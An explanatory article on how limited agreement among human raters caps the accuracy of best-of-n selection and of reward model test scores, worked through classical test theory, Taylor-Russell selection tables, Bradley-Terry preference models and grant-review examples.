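# How rater reliability limits the selection of the best outputs in reward modelling

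## Ratings, reward models and best-of-n selection

Reward modelling turns human judgements of an AI system's outputs into a score that a computer can calculate for any new output. Developers use the score to train language models and to choose among several outputs from a model. The human judgements are noisy. Two people often disagree about which of two answers is better, and the same person may choose differently on another day. Psychologists encountered this problem long ago in personnel selection, where employers use imperfect ratings to pick the top few applicants. Their theory gives the fraction of picks that are right, based on the reliability of the ratings and the share of applicants picked. It is less clear whether the theory applies to reward models, because the picks are based on the scores of a model trained on a great many judgements, rather than on the judgements themselves.

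Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on training language models, illustrates the raw data for a reward model with two chatbot answers to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One correctly describes Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other is a vague answer about light and the atmosphere "and stuff". A person reads both and picks the first. Developers collect thousands of such choices and train a reward model on them. When a user later asks a new question, the chatbot might generate sixteen answers, none of them rated by a person. The reward model scores each one, and the user sees the answer with the highest score.

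Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built an early system of this sort at OpenAI, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their labellers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

### True quality, random error and reliability

The theory of noisy ratings starts from one equation. A rating X is the sum of true quality T and an error E:

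X = T + E

True quality (T) here means the average of an unlimited number of independent ratings of the same output. Nobody can collect that many, so T is theoretical. The error is the difference between one rating and that average, and can come from a rater's tiredness, a misread sentence or a passing mood. Psychologists call this framework classical test theory, and Novick (1965) gave it a formal basis in *The Axioms and Principal Results of Classical Test Theory*. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and are unrelated to true quality and to each other.

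Reliability, written R, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true quality:

R = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Suppose the variance of true quality in a pool of answers is 0.64 and the variance of the error is 0.36. The total variance is 1, so R = 0.64. The standard deviations are 0.8 for true quality and 0.6 for error. If the errors are normally distributed, an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation (0.8) above the pool's mean will still get a below-average rating about one time in eleven.

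We can't calculate R from its definition because nobody observes T, but we can measure it with a second rater. If two people rate the same answers, their ratings are X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂. Their errors are unrelated, so the two sets of ratings move together only because of T, and their covariance is Var(T) = 0.64. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, which are both 1, gives a correlation of 0.64, which equals R. *Methods for Estimating Item-Score Reliability* states the same identity for tests, that reliability equals the correlation between two parallel versions of a test.

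The correlation between one rater and true quality is higher than the correlation between two raters. The covariance of X and T is again 0.64, but the standard deviations are now 1 for the rating and 0.8 for true quality, so the correlation is 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.80, which is the square root of R. It is higher because only one rater's error lowers it, whereas the errors of both raters lower the correlation between them (0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64). Test theorists call √R the reliability index, as *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* notes. Treating the 0.64 correlation between two raters as each rater's correlation with true quality therefore underestimates how well each one tracks it.

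Random error also shrinks when people average. Traub and Rowley (1991) give the example of heart rate and blood pressure, which fluctuate startlingly from one reading to the next, so that researchers take several readings and use the mean. For J raters the error variance falls to Var(E)/J, and the reliability of their average follows from the Spearman–Brown formula:

R_J = J·R / (J·R + 1 − R)

With R = 0.64, the average of two raters has a reliability of 0.78, and the average of four has a reliability of 0.88. The four-rater average correlates with true quality at about 0.94.

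R describes ratings of a particular pool, so the same raters can have a high R on one pool and a low R on another. If the answers in the example were more alike, with a true variance of 0.32 instead of 0.64, and the raters' errors stayed the same size, R would drop to 0.32 / 0.68, or 0.47. Sixteen answers from one chatbot to one question may well be more alike than the answers originally used to measure the raters' reliability.

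### Reliability and validity

High reliability means that ratings are consistent, not that they measure the right thing. Validity is how well a measure captures the thing one cares about. Crump Lab's *Measurement*, a chapter for psychology students, illustrates the difference with a person who believes that index finger length reflects self-esteem and so measures self-esteem with a ruler. Two people with rulers would agree almost perfectly, but they would not be measuring anyone's self-esteem, so the measure has excellent reliability and no validity.

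Raters of chatbot answers can fail in the same way. If they all overrate long answers a little, even an average over unlimited ratings would contain that error. By the definition above, the preference for length therefore counts as part of "true quality". The reliability calculation cannot reveal the error, because a shared error makes raters agree more.

Reliability is worth studying even though validity is what matters, mostly because reliability can be measured. *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) discusses grant review, where a good measure of a project's eventual success often does not exist, arrives years too late, or is disputed. Two reviewers' scores, which can be used to estimate reliability, are available immediately. Low reliability also causes mistakes even when the ratings measure exactly the right thing, so those mistakes are a minimum,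 and any lack of validity adds more.

### From preference labels to a reward model

The measurement model is about ratings on a scale, but most reward models learn from preference labels, each recording which of two outputs a person preferred. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, about the method that uses reward models to train chatbots, describes how companies gather these labels from paid labellers and, increasingly, from ordinary users who see two answers side by side. Some interfaces offer finer choices, such as a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the response to a binary one before training. The label is also purely relative, so the preferred answer may only be the less bad of two wrong ones.

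To get from such choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how quality produces preferences. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each output has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored output's chance rises to 73% with a difference of 1, 88% with a difference of 2 and 95% with a difference of 3. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) therefore stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

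The Bradley–Terry formula is closely related to X = T + E. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spelled out the assumptions that connect them. Every output has a fixed underlying value. A randomly chosen annotator compares two outputs, perceives each one's value plus a personal error, and picks the output with the larger sum. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The two curves have similar shapes. A preference label therefore records only which of two noisy ratings was higher.

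In the running example, suppose two answers differ in true quality by 0.8, which is one standard deviation. A rater's error on each answer has variance 0.36, so if the errors are independent, their difference has variance 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.85. If the errors are also normal, the rater prefers the better answer 83% of the time. The flip rate, the probability that a label favours the worse answer, is therefore 17% for this pair. It rises to 41% for two answers only 0.2 apart. Pairs that are close in quality produce most of the wrong labels, which a single figure for "label noise" does not show.

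Fitting the reward model is then a standard statistical exercise. Developers usually take a language model that already exists and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. For each label they calculate a loss:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))]

The loss is small when the chosen output scores much higher than the rejected one (0.13 for a lead of 2) and large when it scores much lower (2.13 for a deficit of 2). Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the dataset. This is maximum likelihood estimation, a search for the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

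Wrong labels can shrink the fitted score difference between two answers without changing which one scores higher. If 100 people label the pair above and 83 of them prefer the better answer, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 83%, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.6 in favour of the better answer. The fitted difference would be larger without the 17 wrong labels.

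Sun and colleagues point out that each output in a real preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so N outputs come with N/2 labels. They contrast this with a public leaderboard that had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, enough to estimate each chatbot's score from its own record. A reward model has to work from features of the text, which training has linked to people's choices between other answers. It can therefore score an answer that nobody has compared with anything, but errors in the labels can cancel only across different pairs, if they cancel at all.

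### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is the simplest use of a trained reward model. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it as drawing n independent responses to one prompt from the language model, calculating the reward of each, and returning the one with the highest reward. The language model does not change. Anything that can rank the candidates can replace the reward model, such as a human rater or an automatic checker that runs code against tests. Whatever ranks the candidates is called the scorer.

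In personnel selection terms, best-of-n selects a share of 1/n. With sixteen answers the share is 6.25%, as when an employer hires one applicant out of sixteen, and with a hundred it is 1%. A related method, rejection sampling, uses the winning answers as training data. Lambert says it usually involves 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. If developers keep only the top answer for each prompt, 10 to 30 answers give a share of 10% to about 3%. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so the same answer would win if the reward model's scale were stretched or squeezed in any way that preserved the ranking.

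A larger n takes more computation and raises the expected reward of the selected answer. But the reward is only the score the scorer assigns, so an answer can rank first of sixteen because it is good or because the scorer's error favoured it. The classical theory covers this situation. When k candidates are selected, Bartoš and Martinková define the best candidates as the k with the highest true quality. They find that the proportion of correct selections depends only on the reliability of the ratings and the proportion of candidates selected.

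### What noisy raters might limit

Suppose the raters on a project have a reliability of 0.64. If people picked outputs directly from their own ratings, without a reward model, the classical theory would apply unchanged, and we could calculate how often they would pick the right ones.

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it gives the higher score to the output that a person preferred. Some of those preference labels are wrong, so a reward model that ranked every pair correctly would still score below 100%. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, sets an explicit ceiling by treating any accuracy above 78% as suspect. The average designer matched the five-person panel's verdict 74.1% of the time.

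Rater reliability may also limit how accurately the reward model ranks outputs by true quality, whatever its test score. In the running example, a single rater's scores correlate with true quality at 0.80. Can a reward model trained on such raters' labels exceed 0.80 and rank outputs more accurately than any of the raters?

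## How reliability and the selected share determine how many choices are correct

When people pick outputs directly from their own ratings, the fraction of correct picks can be calculated with a method that the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published in 1939. They designed it for employers who used tests to choose among job applicants. It gives the share of new hires who will do the job well, based on three numbers: the correlation between test scores and job performance, which they called validity; the base rate, which is the share of workers who would be satisfactory without the test; and the selection ratio, which is the share of applicants hired.

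O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables*, a textbook reprint, lists the proportion of selected employees who are satisfactory for each combination of the three numbers. In *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, a review for the US Air Force, Roach (1984) calls the tables the first and probably best-known use of utility theory in hiring. They showed that even a slightly valid test could raise the proportion of successful employees above the proportion from random hiring.

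*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, part of the documentation for the statistics package personnelSelectionUtility, gives an example in which half of all applicants would be satisfactory and an employer hires the top 20% on a test with a validity of only 0.35. About 70% of the hires are satisfactory, compared with 50% under random hiring. With a slightly worse test, the employer could still reach 70% by hiring a smaller share of applicants.

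### From hiring tests to noisy ratings

Ratings of grant proposals or chatbot answers usually come without an outside standard of "satisfactory", so Bartoš and Martinková define success by rank. The "best" group is then always the same size as the selected group, which makes the base rate equal to the selected share. With √R in place of validity, Taylor and Russell's three numbers reduce to two, the reliability R and the selected share.

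The new definition of success is much stricter. In the employer example, with a correlation of 0.35 and the top 20% hired, about 70% of the hires are in the better half of applicants, but only 36% are in the true top fifth. Taylor and Russell's employer gets a higher proportion of successful hires by hiring a smaller share of applicants, because the standard for success stays fixed while the test cut-off rises. Under the new definition, the standard rises with the cut-off, so selecting a smaller share lowers the proportion of correct picks.

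The derivation assumes that true quality and rating error are both normally distributed. Ratings and true quality then have a joint normal distribution with correlation √R. When ratings are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, true quality has a variance of R and a standard deviation of √R.

Call the selected share p, and let h be the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area above it. For the top tenth, h is 1.28. Candidates whose rating exceeds h get picked. The candidates who ought to get picked are those whose true quality exceeds √R·h, since true quality has a narrower spread than ratings and the same share must lie above its cut-off. The share correct is the probability of clearing both cut-offs, divided by the probability of clearing the rating cut-off:

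share correct = P(X > h and T > √R·h) / p

In the running example R is 0.64, so the quality cut-off for the top tenth is 0.8 × 1.28, or 1.03. About 5.6% of candidates clear both cut-offs, and dividing by the 10% selected gives a share correct of 56%. In a pool of 10,000 answers, raters would pick 1,000, of which about 562 would belong to the true top 1,000. The other 438 picks would displace 438 better answers.

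The quality cut-off depends on the standard deviation √R, which is easy to confuse with the variance R. Using R instead would lower the cut-off in the example to 0.82, so the top 15% of answers would count as the top tenth.

The probability of clearing both cut-offs has no simple formula in general, but it reduces to a single integral that a computer can evaluate quickly:

share correct = p + (1 / 2πp) · ∫ exp(−h² / (1 + sin θ)) dθ, with θ running from 0 to arcsin(√R)

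The p at the front is the share that random picking would get right, and the integral is what the ratings add. For the top half, h is 0 and the exponential equals 1 throughout, which leaves

share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(√R) / π

With R = 0.64, 79.5% of the answers with above-average ratings also have above-average quality. The arcsine comes from geometry. If we plot each answer as a point, with its true quality on the horizontal axis and its rating error on the vertical axis, each in units of its own standard deviation, the points scatter evenly in every direction from the centre because quality and error are independent and normal. Answers of above-average quality fill the right half of the plane. Answers with above-average ratings fill another half-plane, whose edge is the line where quality and error cancel. With R = 0.64, that edge is tilted 36.9 degrees from the vertical, so the two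 half-planes overlap across 143.1 of their 180 degrees, which is 79.5%.

When the base rate and the selection ratio are equal, the formula should reproduce Taylor and Russell's tables. With both at 5% and a correlation of 0.15, the table reprinted by O'Reilly lists 0.09, and the formula gives 0.089. The software in Waller (2023), *A Taylor-Russell Function for Multiple Predictors*, uses the same joint normal distribution to regenerate a whole 1939 table, for a base rate of 20% and correlations from 0 to 1.

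### Why small selections contain more mistakes

The table below gives the share of choices that are correct for several reliabilities and selected shares. The bottom two rows show what the raters in the running example would achieve if developers averaged two or four ratings of each answer.

| Reliability (R) | Correlation with true quality | Top half | Top tenth | Top sixteenth | Top hundredth |
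|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random picks) | 0 | 50% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 67% | 32% | 27% | 13% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 75% | 47% | 42% | 27% |
| 0.64 (one rater) | 0.80 | 80% | 56% | 52% | 38% |
| 0.78 (two raters) | 0.88 | 84% | 66% | 63% | 51% |
| 0.88 (four raters) | 0.94 | 89% | 75% | 72% | 63% |

The proportion of correct picks falls steeply as the selected share shrinks. Raters who get four in five picks right when choosing the top half get fewer than two in five right when choosing the top hundredth, and 26% right when choosing the top thousandth. For any reliability below 1, the proportion keeps falling towards zero as the share gets smaller.

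The decline comes from regression to the mean. An answer with a very high rating probably had a favourable error, so its true quality is probably less exceptional than its rating. Under the normal model, the expected true quality of an answer is R times its rating. An answer that only just makes the top hundredth has a rating of 2.33 and an expected quality of 0.64 × 2.33 = 1.49, but it needs a quality of 1.86 to belong to the true top hundredth. Given its rating, its quality has a standard deviation of 0.48, so it has only a 22% chance of belonging there. For an answer that only just makes the top tenth, the chance is 33%. An answer on the borderline of the top half has an even chance, because its expected quality is the mean, which is also the threshold for the true top half.

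Ratings can be useful even when the share correct is low. A random pick has a 1% chance of being in the top hundredth, and a pick by a single rater with R = 0.64 is correct 38 times as often. For the top half, the same rater is correct only 1.6 times as often as chance. Bartoš and Martinková note that most errors fall close to the selection boundary, where picking the wrong candidate lowers quality only slightly, so selection can improve quality greatly even when most picks are wrong. In the running example, 98% of the answers picked for the top tenth are better than the pool's average.

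The column for the top sixteenth corresponds to best-of-16 selection with a human rater as the scorer. The 52% in that column is an approximation, because the cut-offs apply to a large pool, and a set of sixteen answers may contain several excellent ones or none. R also has to be the reliability for those sixteen answers, not for a more varied pool.

The scorer need not be human, because the formula uses only ρ, the scorer's correlation with true quality. For a single human rating with random error, ρ equals √R. If a reward model had a ρ of 0.88, and its scores were jointly normal with true quality, it would pick as accurately as the average of two raters in the table. The classical result therefore limits a reward model's accuracy to that of its raters only if the raters' reliability also limits the model's ρ.

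### How many raters it takes

Averaging scores from more raters makes more of the choices correct, but each added rater helps less. With R = 0.64, the share of correct choices when selecting the top tenth rises from 56% with one rater to 66% with two and 75% with four. Reaching 80% takes seven raters per answer, and reaching 90% takes 28.

Under the Spearman–Brown formula, the unreliable part of the average rating's variance, 1 − R_J, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/J as the number of raters J grows. The share of wrong picks shrinks only with the square root of 1 − R_J, so halving it takes about four times as many raters.

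Bartoš and Martinková applied the method to grant review, including 2,076 proposals submitted to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 2014 and 2016. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34, each proposal had 2.79 reviewers on average, and 18% of proposals won funding. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average score:

R_J = 2.79 × 0.34 / (2.79 × 0.34 + 0.66) = 0.59

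The square root of the reliability is 0.77, which makes 60.3% of the picks correct when selecting the top 18%. The other 39.7% are wrong, which matches the figure in the worked example for the paper's *IRR2FPR* software on GitHub. Of roughly 374 funded proposals, about 148 would not have been in the top 18% if an unlimited number of reviewers had scored every proposal.

With one reviewer per proposal, 53% of the picks would be wrong. Doubling the actual number of reviewers to between five and six would reduce this to 31%, and with ten reviewers 24% of the picks would still be wrong. A funder could also try to make each reviewer more reliable through training or clearer instructions. Bartoš and Martinková considered both changes together and found that the error remained fairly high when 18% of proposals were selected.

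Bartoš and Martinková call the share of picks that are wrong, 39.7%, the "false positive rate". Statisticians usually call this the false discovery rate, and use "false positive rate" for the share of undeserving proposals that get picked. The paper's "false negative rate" of 8.7% is the share of rejected proposals that deserved funding, whereas the usual definition is the share of deserving proposals that reviewers rejected. Every wrong pick displaces exactly one deserving proposal, so the two kinds of mistake are equally numerous. The two percentages therefore swap under the standard definitions, giving a false positive rate of 8.7% and a false negative rate of 39.7%.

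### Results for other grant programmes

Across the grant programmes that Bartoš and Martinková examined, the share of wrong picks ranges from 18% to about 75%. The 18% comes from a study of 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, where each proposal had about four reviewers and the funder accepted about half of the proposals. It uses the higher of two estimates of the reliability of a single reviewer's score, 0.37. The 75% comes from proposals that the American Institute of Biological Sciences reviewed between 2009 and 2011. It uses the low end of the published ranges, with two reviewers per proposal, a reliability of 0.14 for a single reviewer's score, and only the top 5% of proposals selected.

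The lowest and highest error rates are 58 percentage points apart, and much of this gap comes from differences in the share of proposals each programme funded. If all the programmes had funded the same share, the largest gap would have been 30 points, or 15 points excluding the lowest reliability estimates. Judging a panel by its error rate alone would therefore penalise it for having little money to give out.

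A later set of 72 proposals at the same institute, from 2014 to 2017, matches the running example. Three reviewers with a reliability of 0.37 each produce an average with a reliability of 0.64. The panel selected between 34% and 38% of the proposals, for which the formula gives an error of about 27%. The share correct is the same whether a reliability of 0.64 comes from one fairly consistent rater or from the average of three inconsistent ones.

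Bartoš and Martinková urge caution about all these figures. Many of the published reliabilities are averages over several disciplines and years. Funding agencies consider more than the average score, so the calculation doesn't describe their final decisions exactly.

### When the model's assumptions fail

To test the formula, Bartoš and Martinková simulated pools of 100, 300 and 1,000 applicants whose true quality was known. They generated ratings, estimated the reliability from those ratings, and compared the formula's prediction with the number of correct selections, repeating each condition 1,000 times. When quality and errors were normally distributed, as the theory assumes, the formula showed little or no bias, whatever share of applicants was selected.

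They then violated the formula's assumptions in several ways. In one set of simulations, true quality was skewed to the right, so a few applicants stood far above the rest. The formula usually underestimated how many choices were correct in small selections and overestimated it in large ones. This makes sense because outstanding candidates are easier to recognise despite noise than the normal model implies, while the crowded lower end is harder to sort. A pool of chatbot answers with a few brilliant and many mediocre ones might show the same pattern, and a pool with a few terrible answers might show the opposite.

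In another set of simulations, the researchers reversed the ratings of 10% of the applicants, so those ratings no longer reflected the applicants' quality. The formula overestimated the share of choices that were correct. Its overestimate of the probability of a correct selection was largest when about half of the applicants were selected. Adding raters reduced the bias in the other simulations but did not reliably reduce it in this one. Averaging reduces errors that differ between raters, but it doesn't correct an applicant's ratings when they are all wrong in the same direction.

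The formula's predictions deviated most when raters were not interchangeable. Differences between raters made up 10% of the total variance, as might happen if some were stricter than others. The formula then overestimated how many choices would be correct in small selections and underestimated it in large ones, and its predictions were much less accurate overall. The errors were extreme when ratings were few and reliability was low. This combination is common in preference data, where many outputs have a single label and different people label different outputs. Pairwise labels remove one source of error, because a strict rater is strict towards both outputs.

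### Why one selection can differ from the average

The formula gives the average share correct over many selections. The result of any one selection can be very different from that average, especially with few picks. If someone picks a single answer, the share correct is either 0% or 100%.

If a rater with R = 0.64 picks 10 answers from 100, the expected number of correct picks is 5.6, but the actual number varies by chance. If we treat the picks as independent, which is only approximately true in a fixed pool, the number correct follows a binomial distribution, with a 9% chance of three or fewer and an 11% chance of eight or more. Chance still matters when each pick is very likely to be correct. In an example from personnelSelectionUtility, an employer makes 20 hires, each with a 91% chance of success, and there is a 27% chance that fewer than 18 succeed.

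Bartoš and Martinková show the same effect in a simulated pool of 100 applicants with five ratings each and a single-rater reliability of 0.30. As they changed the number of applicants selected, the actual share of wrong picks ranged from 0% to 100%, varying most when they selected few applicants.

For the NIH selection, uncertainty about the reliability estimate alone puts the expected error between 38.0% and 41.6%. Even in a selection this large, luck in which proposals got favourable scores widens the range, giving a 95% prediction interval of 33.1% to 46.5%.

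Best-of-n selection makes one pick per prompt, so a developer can't judge a scorer from a few prompts. If about half of a scorer's picks are correct, the share of correct picks over 1,000 independent prompts will usually fall within about three percentage points of its expected value.

### Imperfect validity adds further mistakes

All these figures assume that the ratings are perfectly valid. Bartoš and Martinková point out that ratings rarely are, so the computed error is a lower bound on the real error.

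Taylor and Russell's original formula can show the size of the additional loss, because it used the correlation with job performance itself, which reflected both problems. Suppose the average opinion of unlimited raters correlates at 0.90 with the real usefulness of an answer. If a single rater's random errors are unrelated to usefulness, that rater's correlation with usefulness is 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.72. The share of picks that belong to the most useful tenth then falls from 56% to 49%. Adding raters would raise the correlation to at most 0.90, so even unlimited ratings would leave about 31% of the picks wrong.

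## What agreement between raters implies for label accuracy and test scores

The selection formulas use the reliability R, but preference datasets rarely report it. They usually report an agreement rate, the percentage of pairs on which two people preferred the same output. We can calculate R and the percentage of correct labels from the agreement rate, but the results depend on what we assume about how raters make mistakes. An agreement rate of 72% does not mean that R is 0.72 or that 72% of the labels are correct.

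### Converting agreement into reliability

Suppose we draw two answers at random from the pool in the running example, and each rater judges the difference in their quality. This difference has twice the variance of a single rating in both parts, 1.28 for true quality and 0.72 for error. The differences that two raters perceive therefore have a correlation of 1.28 / 2 = 0.64, which equals R, the correlation for single ratings.

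Two raters agree when their perceived differences have the same sign. If two normal variables have means of zero and a correlation of c, they have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π. This follows from the same overlapping half-planes that gave the share correct for the top half. Two raters' perceived differences have a correlation of R, and one rater's perceived difference has a correlation of √R with the true difference. Therefore

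agreement rate = 1/2 + arcsin(R) / π

label accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√R) / π

Label accuracy is the share of labels that favour the truly better answer, or one minus the average flip rate. With R = 0.64, raters agree on 72% of pairs and each rater is right on 80%. Agreement is lower than accuracy because an error by either rater can cause a disagreement.

To start from a published agreement rate, we reverse the first formula:

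R = sin(π × (agreement rate − 1/2))

Agreement of 63% gives an R of about 0.40 and a label accuracy of 72%. At 73% agreement, these rise to about 0.66 and 80% respectively. The running example is realistic by this measure, since Stiennon and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data for their summarisation reward model.

The result applies to the pairs used to measure agreement. When Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement between labellers and researchers, they left out pairs where either person was indifferent. Those are mostly close calls, so dropping them raises the agreement rate, and an R calculated from it will be too high for the full set of pairs.

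### If every label had the same flip rate

A simpler and very common model ignores how far apart the two answers are. Every label is right with the same probability q, whatever the pair, and raters err independently. Two raters then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement rate − 1)) / 2

For 73% agreement, q is 84%, compared with 80% under the normal model.

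| Agreement rate | R | Label accuracy, normal model | Label accuracy, constant flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.40 | 72% | 75% |
| 72% | 0.64 | 80% | 83% |
| 73% | 0.66 | 80% | 84% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 86% | 89% |

The two models differ because real errors concentrate on close pairs. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are easy and half are hard, and a rater prefers the better answer 95% of the time on easy pairs but only 60% of the time on hard ones. Average label accuracy is 77.5%. Two raters agree on 90.5% of the easy pairs and 52% of the hard ones, or 71% overall. If we assumed a constant flip rate, we would infer from that 71% a label accuracy of 83%, which is about five points too high.

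*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives an identity that explains the error. Count a vote for one output as +1 and a vote for the other as −1, and let μ be the average vote on a pair. Two raters then disagree on that pair with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Agreement therefore depends on μ², while accuracy depends on μ itself, and squaring gives extra weight to pairs with lopsided votes. The constant-flip formula takes the square root of the average μ², which is never smaller than the average μ and equals it only if every pair is equally hard.

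The constant-flip figure is therefore the highest label accuracy that an agreement rate allows. The lowest is the agreement rate itself, which would be the accuracy if some pairs were obvious to everyone and raters chose at random on the rest. With 73% agreement, label accuracy is between 73% and 84%, as long as there is no pair for which most raters prefer the worse answer.

### Which model fits real disagreements

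*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests how well a training method copes with two kinds of simulated annotator mistakes: label flips at a constant rate, and flips that become more likely as the margin shrinks. It describes the second kind as more realistic. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest, between a model's summary and a human-written one. A constant flip rate would have produced the same agreement on both.

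Testing the models against a single dataset takes at least four labels per pair of outputs. Three are not enough when there are only two options, because the agreement rate between two raters already determines how often all three agree, whatever the pattern of errors. Three raters who all agree form three agreeing pairs, and a two-to-one split gives one agreeing pair.

The graphic design dataset *TASTE* has labels from five designers for each of 4,320 pairs, and it reports how often the designers split each way. These splits imply that two designers agreed on only 57.6% of pairs. The table shows the splits each model predicts when we set its one parameter to match that rate.

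| Split among five designers | Observed | Normal model | Constant flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.3% | 17.4% | 16.5% |
| 4 to 1 | 36.1% | 35.8% | 38.6% |
| 3 to 2 | 46.6% | 46.8% | 44.9% |

The normal model fits almost exactly, while the constant-flip-rate model predicts too many 4–1 splits and too few 5–0 and 3–2 splits. The 4,320 pairs are not independent tests because they share images and designers, but the pattern is what we would expect if errors concentrate on close pairs.

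### The constant-flip correction in TripScore

Researchers often use the constant-flip model to correct a test score for noise in the labels. Qu, Xiao and colleagues did this in *TripScore* (2025) for an automatic scorer of travel itineraries at the booking company Trip.com. They asked 203 travel specialists to judge 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three specialists per pair. Each specialist could choose A, B or neither.

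With three options, the model assumes that a specialist who is wrong is equally likely to choose either wrong option. If each specialist is right with probability r, two specialists agree with probability r² + (1 − r)²/2. The observed agreement of 71.69% gives r = 83.9%. The scorer matched the experts' verdict on 60.29% of pairs, which Qu and colleagues converted into a 68.9% match with the unseen truth by applying the same reasoning to a scorer and a specialist. They describe this as 82.1% of the "human reliability ceiling" (68.9 / 83.9 = 0.821). But 83.9% is the estimated accuracy of one specialist, and the model allows a scorer to be more accurate than that, so a perfect scorer would reach 119% of this ceiling.

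The correction also seems too large. It assumes that the scorer's 60.29% came from comparisons with individual specialists, but Qu and colleagues calculated it against the majority vote of three. Under their model, when three specialists produce a majority, it is right about 96% of the time. Using 96% instead of 83.9% reduces the corrected score from 68.9% to about 62%.

As a check, Qu and colleagues calculated how often all three specialists should agree. The model predicts about 59%, and the observed figure was 59.0%. This is weak support for a constant flip rate, because with only two options the figure would have been 57.5% whether or not the rate was constant, and the third option leaves only a little room for the model to be wrong.

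### The highest score a reward model can reach

The same mathematics gives the highest score a reward model can reach on a test made of human labels. A perfect reward model matches a label exactly when the label is right, so it scores 80% in the running example. A reward model that is as good as a single rater and makes independent errors matches another rater's labels 72% of the time, as often as two raters match each other.

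A model that ranks outputs as well as a human therefore scores the same as humans do when compared with each other, and a better model can score higher. How a reward model could become better at ranking outputs than the people who trained it is a separate question. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement statistics, says it was long assumed that human agreement is the upper bound, and that language models that match or exceed human reliability now challenge this assumption.

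For a reward model whose scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, the expected score against single labels is

test score = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ × √R) / π

This assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the reward model's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. With R = 0.64, a reward model as accurate as the average of two raters (ρ = 0.88) scores 75%, and one as accurate as the average of four (ρ = 0.94) scores 77%. Going from one rater's accuracy to perfect accuracy raises the score by only about seven points. On a test of 1,000 labels the standard error is about 1.3 points, so developers could easily miss a large improvement in the upper part of that range.

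In the running example, a reward model can score above 80% if it predicts the errors of the people who labelled the test set. That could happen if the same few people also labelled the training data and their errors were consistent.

In most other cases the test score understates how often the reward model is right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves, without assuming normality, that a classifier's rate of agreement with human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy under one condition. When a label is wrong, the classifier must be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. With two options, it must be right on more than half of the mislabelled pairs. A reward model that has learned the raters' mistakes may fail this condition.

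### Testing against several raters

Developers can raise the ceiling by collecting several labels for each test pair and using the majority label. The table gives the expected scores in the running example. The last row shows the limit as the number of raters grows.

| Test label | Model as good as one rater | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 72% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 75% | 85% |
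| Majority of five | 77% | 88% |
| Unlimited raters | 80% | 100% |

The ceiling rises slowly because extra raters help least on close pairs, where each rater is nearly guessing. If the flip rate were the same for every pair and agreement were still 72%, a majority of three raters would be right 92% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues found that using the majority vote of three labellers instead of one labeller's vote raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers were no more reliable than another labeller, the normal model would predict 75% and the constant-flip model 78%. The result does not clearly favour either model, and the researchers may well have been more consistent than the labellers.

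Adding more test pairs does not raise the maximum accuracy that noisy labels allow. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from 16,038 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Each pair has one vote, and the accuracy measure leaves out ties. Frick and colleagues cite the dataset's size as a way to reduce the effect of noise in individual labels. More pairs make the accuracy figure more precise, but a perfect reward model would still lose a point for every vote that favoured the worse answer. The benchmark also compares the reward model's overall ranking of 20 chatbots with the voters' ranking. Each chatbot took part in about 1,600 comparisons, so random errors in the votes largely cancel in this ranking.

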